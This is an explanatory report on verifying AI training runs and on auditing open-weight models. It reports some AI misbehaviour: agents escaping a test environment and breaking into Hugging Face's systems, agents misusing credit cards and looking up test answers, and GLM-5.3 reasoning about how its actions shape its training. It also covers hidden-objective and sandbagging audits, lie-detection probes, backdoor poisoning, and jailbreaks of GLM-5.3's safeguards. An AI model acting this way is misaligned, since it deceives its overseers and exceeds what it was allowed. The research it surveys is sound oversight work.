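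Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier can defeat this attack by requiring closely spaced checkpoints. They then built new attacks that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. The paper, whose co-authors include all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, traced the weakness to two parts of the verification process. The tolerance for noise can conceal a forgery, and the rule for choosing which changes to check lets a forger influence the choice so that the selected changes pass. The paper concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works. Researchers cannot yet say precisely how much noise honest training produces, or whether only one training path could have led to a given set of weights.

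### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud applied the method to training data. In their scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

The developer must also derive its random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) from the data itself. It hashes every document, joins the hashes together with one small number of its own choosing, and hashes the result. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing one bit of any document changes the order completely. A developer therefore can't take a finished model and search for an innocent dataset to match it, because each candidate dataset would imply a different order, which the checkpoints would not fit. The rule also blocks the doctored data in Zhang's attack, since the forger has to fix the data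 before knowing which weights it will be used to update.

To test whether the checkpoints fit, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. They measure this for a document *d* and weights *W* as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*,

where the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. In a genuine transcript, M tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d* and then fades. Invented checkpoints lack the jump. If a developer has spliced two runs together, the model's memory of earlier documents breaks off at the splice. A verifier can see these patterns with 1% of the data, and the tests add about 1.3% to the computing cost of training. Retraining a suspicious stretch costs extra.

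Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 (124 million weights) and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The tests detected the splices, the interpolated checkpoints, and cases where a developer had skipped even a small share of the declared documents.

Undeclared documents are harder to find because the verifier doesn't have them and can't test whether the model remembers them. But they make the weights change more than they should. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one stretch of training, the change in weights was suspiciously large, and retraining confirmed the problem. A developer could offset the change by leaving out some declared documents, or keep it small by adding fewer undeclared ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches, and that it cannot yet detect copyright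 violations or inserted backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to insert a backdoor, far fewer than the method can detect. The rule for the seed also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because that data doesn't exist until training is under way.

So the method would probably expose the company if hospital records made up much of its real training data, but probably not if it had added only a few thousand. It gives only probable assurance because the verifier checks part of the training run and has to allow for noise in that part. Checking more of the run makes the assurance stronger, but removing the noise requires bitwise reproducibility.

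### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If machines that run a training job correctly always produce identical bits, any mismatch is evidence of an error or fraud. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses this to settle disputes when a client gives the same job to two or more suppliers. The client accepts the results if they agree; otherwise, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

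In a training run of 8,000 steps, each supplier sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first point where they disagree, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. Both suppliers repeat those steps with 20 finer checkpoints, narrowing it to 20 steps, then repeat those to find the first step where their results differ. Altogether they repeat about 5% of the run. One step still contains many separate operations, such as matrix multiplications, so the suppliers next send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee does that one calculation to see who was right. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

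An honest supplier always wins such a dispute, but there has to be one. If every supplier cheats, the referee ends up accepting a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong result there is no dispute to settle. For a published model, this means that someone other than the developer must first repeat the entire run. Arun and colleagues made it cheap to resolve a disagreement, but a second opinion costs as much as before. (A cryptographic proof needs no second supplier, but they put its cost at no less than 10,000 times that of the computation itself.)

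The procedure relies on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps lets a chip compute these sums in parallel but fixes the order of addition within each. In Arun and colleagues' tests, this made training a model with a billion weights take 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a smaller chip. At the time, the library could use only one GPU, whereas developers train large models on many at once.

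### OPEN-1B

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn (2026) extended the approach to a cluster of 48 H100 GPUs. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a tool that lets anyone replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the result bit for bit.

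To get identical results on different hardware, RepOps has to remove every source of variation in the arithmetic. It adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after each operation, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips turn extremely small numbers into zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

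Random numbers were another problem, because the same seed gives different numbers on different chips. This happens because an ordinary generator keeps a running state, while a GPU spreads the draws over thousands of parallel units. Donaghy and colleagues used a counter-based generator, which computes the *i*-th random number directly from the seed and *i*. Any machine can compute the five-millionth number without producing the ones before it, however many processors share the work.

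The order of the data usually also depends on the size of the cluster. In OPEN-1B, the seed and the list of data files determine a single stream of text, which the program cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when *m* is divided by *R*. Window 100 went to GPU 4 in the cluster of 48 GPUs and goes to GPU 0 on an auditor's single-GPU machine, but its text and its place in the stream stay the same.

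Finally, the GPUs have to combine their gradients, the adjustments to the weights each has calculated from its share of the data. With standard software, the order of this sum depends on the layout of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the same gradients on one device gave a total that differed by about one part in a hundred billion. This difference is harmless in training but enough to make a bitwise comparison fail, so they fixed the order. The eight GPUs in each machine, or node, add their gradients in numerical order. The six nodes then add their totals in pairs, combine the first two pairs, and add the third.

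An auditor's computer does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another, adds the gradients in the same order and updates the weights. The auditor then compares the result with the hash Gensyn published for that step, which covers the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. The initial weights also come from the seed, so an auditor can regenerate them. Otherwise, a developer could train on private data first and present the result as a random starting point.

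### The price

The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training, on six nodes with eight GPUs each. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times the resources of training with optimized PyTorch, but this estimate does not account for everything they measured on the six nodes.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 | – |
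| Reproducible, 8-bit, no hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, hashing every step (as in the released run) | 169,400 | 6.7 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit, no hashing | 129,100 | 8.8 |

Hashing took about 6 seconds a step, roughly a fifth of the running time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that by computing the hashes on the GPUs. They also used 8-bit numbers to save time, but after 400 billion tokens the model's loss had drifted about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data. For comparison, OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text fell by 0.2 over its last 350 billion tokens. The slow network between the nodes also slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a single node, the 8-bit version of RepOps was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, and the 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower.

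The model scored lower than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, averaging 25.4 on ten benchmarks against 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to training on a tenth as many tokens, the most they could manage at this training speed.

Open developers already work on a much larger scale than OPEN-1B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on 18 trillion tokens that anyone can follow live. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, so the run needs more than 600 times as much computation as OPEN-1B. The Marin team also published a prediction of the finished model's score on a standard benchmark. A live log and a published prediction are difficult to fake afterwards and cost almost nothing, but they don't let an outsider confirm which data produced the weights.

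### Dividing up the audit

Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years at the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report. They propose that many people each check a small part.

The run had 80,957 steps. If a coordinator assigns each step to a different auditor, 80,957 checks cover every step. If auditors choose steps at random instead, they will check some several times and miss others. The chance that *n* random checks all miss one forged step is (1 − 1/80,957)ⁿ. This is still 37% after 80,957 checks and falls to 5% after about 243,000. Covering every step would take about 960,000 random checks on average.

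Random checks work much better against widespread cheating than against a single forged step. If 1% of the steps were forged, about 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a dishonest developer may need to forge only one step, since it can change the weights however it likes in that step. The main constraint is that a very large change would stand out in a comparison of neighbouring checkpoints.

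It is more practical to assign auditors the stretches between checkpoints than single steps. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who wants to check step 5,050 has to load the checkpoint at step 5,000 and compute the next 50 steps. The run has 810 of these 100-step stretches, and recomputing one would take a single H100 about a day.

An auditor assigned a stretch of training to replay may report a match without doing the work. Anyone can confirm a reported mismatch by replaying the same stretch, but a false report of a match looks just like a true one. A sound scheme would assign every stretch to at least two unconnected people and add random checks that nobody can predict.

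It is unclear how much of the run outsiders have checked, and so far there is better evidence that they can audit it than that they have. Donaghy and colleagues give no count of outside checks. Their own evidence comes from restarting the run several times after it stopped and comparing hashes for the steps they repeated. In mid-November 2026, the lists of recent news and research on Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, did not mention the model.

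Gensyn has a commercial interest in this kind of verification. Its paper on the protocol, *Verde*, presents it as a way to check untrusted suppliers in a market for computing power. Gensyn advertised deterministic verification when it launched a sale of its own digital token in December 2025, and in 2026 it opened prediction markets in which AI models decide the outcomes. *OPEN-1B*'s nine authors all work there. This is a reason to be careful with the company's cost comparisons and with its claim that other open models are not fully verifiable. It matters less for the replay, which an auditor can do without trusting Gensyn's motives. A poster on the library by researchers from Gensyn and New York University won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Best Poster Award* (2026).

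### What a match proves

If auditors replayed every stretch and all the hashes matched, they would know that the published data and code, starting from the published seed, produced exactly these weights. This would rule out both forms of cheating described at the start, even if the company had hidden only one document. The company's claim about medical records would then depend only on whether the published corpus contains any, which outsiders can investigate by searching it.

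The audit would not show that the model behaves well. A model trained on poisoned documents would pass if the developer had published them, since the model did train on the published data. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing does not remove biases, although it lets people know where to look for them. A developer could also train several models and release the one it liked best, and a replay would reveal nothing about the others.

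The audit covers only the steps from the dataset to the base model. Donaghy and colleagues took their data from four public collections and relied largely on the makers of those collections to filter it. Replaying the training cannot verify that filtering. *Project Greenhouse* raises a harder case, a public dataset generated by a proprietary model. Outsiders could check every step of training on such data and still be unable to recreate the data itself. The published hashes also do not cover versions of OPEN-1B that have been fine-tuned or put behind a system prompt and filters.

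Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as "proprietary". If auditors have to use a compiled copy from the developer, a match shows only that the developer's software gave the same result twice. A library that secretly altered one calculation would do so in both the training run and the audit, so auditors would still have to trust the developer. They can partly make up for this by repeating some steps in ordinary PyTorch, with the same 8-bit rounding, and checking that the results are close. That would catch a large alteration, but auditors would again have to allow for noise, which bitwise reproducibility was meant to make unnecessary.

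A proprietary library is also a problem for later audits. Gensyn does not guarantee that outputs will stay bit-for-bit identical across versions. Its tool for running finished models, which uses RepOps, downloads closed components from the company's servers, and version 0.6.0 changed the exact output of one operation. Some results from the previous version no longer pass the check in the current release, and the company tells users to verify them with the old version. An auditor of OPEN-1B would likewise need the version of the library that Gensyn used for training, or one that gives identical bits, for as long as anyone wants to check the model.

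The method does not have to be proprietary. Arun and colleagues took the idea of fixing the order of operations from RepDL, an open-source library that Microsoft released in 2023. If a second library, written from a public specification, produced the same hashes, auditors would no longer have to trust Gensyn's library.

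## Testing a model whose weights are public

Replaying a training run shows where a model's weights came from, but someone has to run the model to learn how it behaves. Outsiders usually have little besides the weights to work with.

People normally use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their text to the company's computers and returns the reply. The company decides who may connect, how much they may use it and which version answers. People who download a model's weights can run it without these limits.

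The simplest benefit of public weights is that a tester can show exactly which version she tested. She can publish a hash of the weight files with her results, and anyone whose files give the same hash has the same weights. Through an API, she knows the version only by the company's name for it, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that companies can change what they serve without telling users. A model also includes files besides its weights. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes with a chat template, a file that turns a conversation and a list of available tools into the text given to the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post about running Kimi K2 on the vLLM software, tells readers to use copies whose template is newer than a certain commit. A commit's hash identifies one state of all the files in a repository, so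 it identifies the template as well as the weights.

A tester who has the weights also needs nobody's permission. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation that needed the developer's permission. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

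Public weights allow tests that a company's interface rarely supports. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes an input) and the gradients, and it allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers materials such as the model's training data, code and internal test results. A developer who publishes only the weights gives everyone white-box access but almost no outside-the-box access.

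### What more access is worth

When Casper and colleagues wrote, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had only black-box access and a few documents. Their paper gives several reasons why this is too little. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so testers pick those that look relevant and miss rare failures such as backdoors. They can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

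Public weights let testers use white-box methods, which can reveal behaviour that prompting alone may miss. With gradients, a tester can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a model has but does not show. A little extra training is unlikely to teach a hard skill from nothing, so if it makes the model competent, the skill was probably there already.

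*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. It reasons that people receive a system's outputs, so testing those outputs accurately reflects how the system behaves in practice, whatever is inside it.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. The value of access depended heavily on the audit. When probes estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, more queries helped but access to the model's internals barely did, which makes sense because the answer is a difference between two average outputs. Another audit was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response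 to some other input. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no output did no better than chance at this, and access to internal layers helped a lot.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with system prompts instructing them either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes without access to hidden layers reached 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. Probes that also had access to the layer nearest the output reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

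These probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. On kinds they were not trained on, even the probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. On one of the new kinds, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not otherwise give, the probes for two of the models performed at about chance. Adding training transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting the new kinds. White-box access makes a known form of deception easy to detect, but if such a probe finds no deception, that is weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving people in some other way.

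### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw and another group tries to find it. Marks and others (2025) trained a language model with the hidden objective of giving whatever answers it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Of the four teams that investigated it, the three with the weights and training data found the objective, and the one with only API access did not.

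The successful teams attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data, and applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. The game is good evidence that deeper access helps, but only four teams took part, and the winners had both the weights and the training data. Someone testing an ordinary open-weight model has the weights without the data, and no team in the game worked with that level of access.

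*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that the experiment can run many times. It uses 56 models fine-tuned from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

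| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply. These tools did no better than chat without a second model to vary the prompts. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups, but made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

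Public weights can help even with the three best tools, which Sheshadri and colleagues class as black-box, because these tools require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A company's API may not allow this control, but anyone running the weights has it. The internal tools may also have done poorly because of the agent's limits. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool or could not tell it from noise, and a human expert might have made better use of it.

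Nobody yet knows how reliably such audits find flaws that no one planted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests, but it involved only ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate a detection rate. Several methods that looked promising, including some that examine activations, were tried only after the investigators knew the answers.

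### Independent tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using the API of the developer, Z.ai. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that one, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

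Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's private test, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI says GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse in CAISI's tests than in its developer's technical report. A private test is harder to train for, but outsiders can't repeat it. They also can't repeat CAISI's measurements of the strongest American models, because the companies switched off safeguards for CAISI that remain on for everyone else.

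Having a model's weights can let testers run more tests. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute did not have the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 when they assessed it in July 2026, shortly before the weights' planned release. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

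Government testers can also keep their results to themselves. A former US official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. When a model's weights are public, other people can test it themselves without waiting for the government's results.

The people who test an open model may be its developer's competitors. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an obvious interest in that comparison. But Z.ai and everyone else can run GLM-5.3 and dispute the result, which they couldn't do if Anthropic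 had tested a private copy.

Researchers at Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deceptive AI, were reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3 when they unexpectedly noticed the model reasoning about its own training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). It sometimes considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

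In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model could apply the same reasoning to bad goals, behaving well during training so that training doesn't change them. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to reason about how its answers would be scored. The published weights cannot confirm this because they show only the result of training. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to examine models throughout training, which would require checkpoints and records of the training runs. They also urge developers who see such reasoning to disclose it.

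### Checking what a hosting company serves

Many open-weight models are too large for their users' machines, so people rent access from hosting companies. A host can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by quietly substituting a smaller one. It may also set the model up badly. Customers can't hash the files on the host's computer, but they or someone they trust can run a reference copy from the public weights and compare its replies with the host's.

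Two copies of the same model will normally give different replies, because a language model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. The comparison therefore has to be statistical. Gao and colleagues devised a test that needs only the replies. It lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. From these counts it calculates

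*D* = (average matches between two reference replies) + (average matches between two host replies) − 2 × (average matches between a reference reply and a host reply).

If both sides run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be near zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Tomorrow will be", and each side gives four replies, with each word counting as one token.

| Reference copy | Host |
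|---|---|
| warm and sunny | cold and wet |
| warm and dry | cold and windy |
| warm with showers | cold with snow |
| warm but windy | cold but dry |

The six pairs of reference replies have 7 matches, an average of 1.17. The host's replies have the same average. The 16 mixed pairs have 8 matches, an average of 0.5. So *D* is 1.17 + 1.17 − 2 × 0.5, or 1.33.

To judge whether 1.33 is large, the tester calculates *D* for every possible labelling of the replies. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight replies "reference" and the other four "host", and all 70 would be equally likely if both sides ran the same model. Only the true labelling and the one that swaps the two labels give a *D* of 1.33 or more, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/70, or 2.9%. At the usual 5% level, the tester would conclude that the host is serving something different.

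Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with about ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. At the 5% significance level, the test detected quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time (the median across cases). It nearly always detected a completely different model, but it detected a substitute from the same Llama family only about three times in four.

They then tested 31 services offered by nine companies in summer 2024, each running one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Every Perplexity service failed, and on one task its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would alter the output. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded a host that passed every test, Together AI.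 The paper says the work was not shared with that company before publication.)

A host can fail the test without cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model, even from a reputable host, and attributed them to the software that runs the model. It also found the test much weaker than Gao and colleagues had. For small models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. A tester should first run the test on her own hardware against a deliberately quantized copy of the model, to see what it can detect.

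Running a reference copy also gives the tester its output probabilities, which allow other tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and others, which takes a single reply from the host for each prompt and typically 100 from the reference copy. It then finds where the host's words rank in the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, the host's replies should be spread evenly through the ranking. Checking is even easier if the host uses an agreed random seed, because the reference copy should then make the same random choices and produce almost the same text, with small differences due to rounding.

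Moonshot has been checking the hosts of Kimi K2 in a different way. Its customers often use the model as an agent that calls tools such as a search engine, and a badly formed call can ruin a long task. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents one version of the check, which sends a host Moonshot's own set of prompts and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's official API. An F1 score measures how closely the host's copy matches the official API in when it calls a tool. If the official API calls a tool on 100 prompts and the host on 80, with 72 in common, the score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80), or 0.8. The other measure is the share of the host's calls that are in a valid format.

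Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which published results from 15 November 2025, reports "significant differences" in tool calls between hosts. It warns that customers who choose on price and speed may overlook them. The vLLM post on Kimi K2 links some failed calls to outdated chat templates, a software fault that would spoil the results even of a host with exactly the right weights.

Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it was judging competitors by comparing them with its own service. That weakens the verification, because outsiders cannot confirm what runs behind Moonshot's API. Anyone with enough computing power can instead run a copy of the model from the public weights, use it as the standard, and test Moonshot's API in the same way.

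### What a test of the weights misses

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public set of programming problems and by 19 on CAISI's private test. The difference may be due to contamination, meaning that GLM-5.2's training data included some of the public problems, or the private test may measure something the model is worse at. Researchers can't tell which from the weights alone and would need the training data.

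A model's weights don't include a product's system prompt or filters, and CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API could give different results, especially on safeguards. Anyone who runs the model can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals. CAISI did not test such versions, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Even for the exact files tested, a good result covers only the kinds of request that the testers made. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who ran the right weights but asked only in English could have missed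 the censorship, even after repeating every question many times.

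## Repeating published evaluations and checking for leaked test questions

To repeat a published score, a tester needs the right weights and the details of how the developer ran the test. These include the exact questions, the prompts that present them and any tools the model could use, such as a search engine or a place to run code. She also needs the sampling settings, such as how random each word choice is, how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. She needs the grading code because it determines, for example, whether "0.5" counts as a match for "1/2". She can run the test without the transcripts (full records of what the model wrote and did), but if her score differs from the published one, she will have little chance of finding out why without them.

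### One model, two scores

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) correctly reports scores of both 100% and 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. It consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing.

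The two scores come from different setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features the model's developer built for long tasks. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes the older parts of a long conversation, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had objected to the standard setup that July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's software and 38.3% with the two settings enabled. ARC Prize's software deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models'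 scores, but others can repeat this comparison because anyone can play the public games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Both sides have a point. A shared minimal setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted setup is closer to what customers use. ARC Prize now reports both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the version before GPT-6.2:

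| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points, and the model scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. In the adapted setup, reasoning effort hardly changed the score. OpenAI promoted the best of the six adapted runs, which scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. The 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% come from different setups as well as different models. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

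The setup can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model and puts GPT-6.2 first with 100% and Fable 5.2 behind it with 97.72%. Fable's score there must also come from an adapted setup, since it is far above its standard score.

A reader also has to know the grading rule. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, rather than scoring the share of games solved. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

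Outsiders can repeat part of this evaluation. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, its policy and 25 demonstration games, but it computes the official scores on unpublished games. Each of the twelve runs in the table cost between $17,000 and $50,000. In the adapted setup, which produced the higher scores, even ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that passes from one request to the next, so those runs are harder to inspect.

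### How precise a score is

Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 4 points either way. This range accounts for chance in which questions the test's makers chose. Halving the range takes four times as many questions. Government testers based their estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on 41 tasks. With that many tasks, a score of 70% would have a 95% range of about 14 points either way.

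A repeat run on the same 500 questions will usually differ from the original score by less than 4 points, because the questions are the same. Randomness in the model's wording still causes some variation, which a tester can reduce by averaging the scores of several answers to each question.

Readers can compare two models much more precisely if they have the result for every question. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 73% on the same 500 questions. If readers have only these totals, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 5.6 points, so the gap could easily be luck. Now suppose the developer also publishes the individual results, and B solved 27 questions that A missed, while A solved 12 that B missed. The other 461 questions don't help to separate the models. The margin of error on B's lead of 15 questions is about 1.96 × √39, or 12 questions, which is 2.4 points, so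 B is probably better.

These margins don't account for differences in setup. If two testers give the model different tools or memory, adding questions will make the estimate of the gap between their scores more precise but won't remove the gap.

### What transcripts reveal

OpenAI read transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found the fault it complained of, a test setup that kept erasing the model's reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had examined 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from those two models and released its analysis software. OpenAI says this prompted it to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's games, in which the model dwelt on each action and made little progress. The score alone would have suggested a weak model rather than a faulty setup.

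Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in 2025, used one shared program to run nine models on nine tests of AI agents. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the team published all the logs. Using a language model to help read the logs, the researchers found agents that misused credit cards while booking flights. They also found agents that searched for the test on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and an agent that looks up the answer this way can get the same score as one that works it out.

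Shared software like this removes many accidental differences between testers. Where testers use different programs, a common file format helps. Every Eval Ever, a project of a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, collects results from many sources in one format that can record the settings as well as the score.

For some tests, publishing the transcripts would be dangerous. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what developers should disclose, including what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. A report that follows the standard lets an expert judge whether the test was sensible, but not whether the developer got the result it reports.

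### Equivalent questions in open training data

A precise, repeatable score can still mislead if the model was trained on the test questions. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately reports overlap between its training data and test questions, so most of what outsiders know about this overlap comes from models with public training data. One is Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

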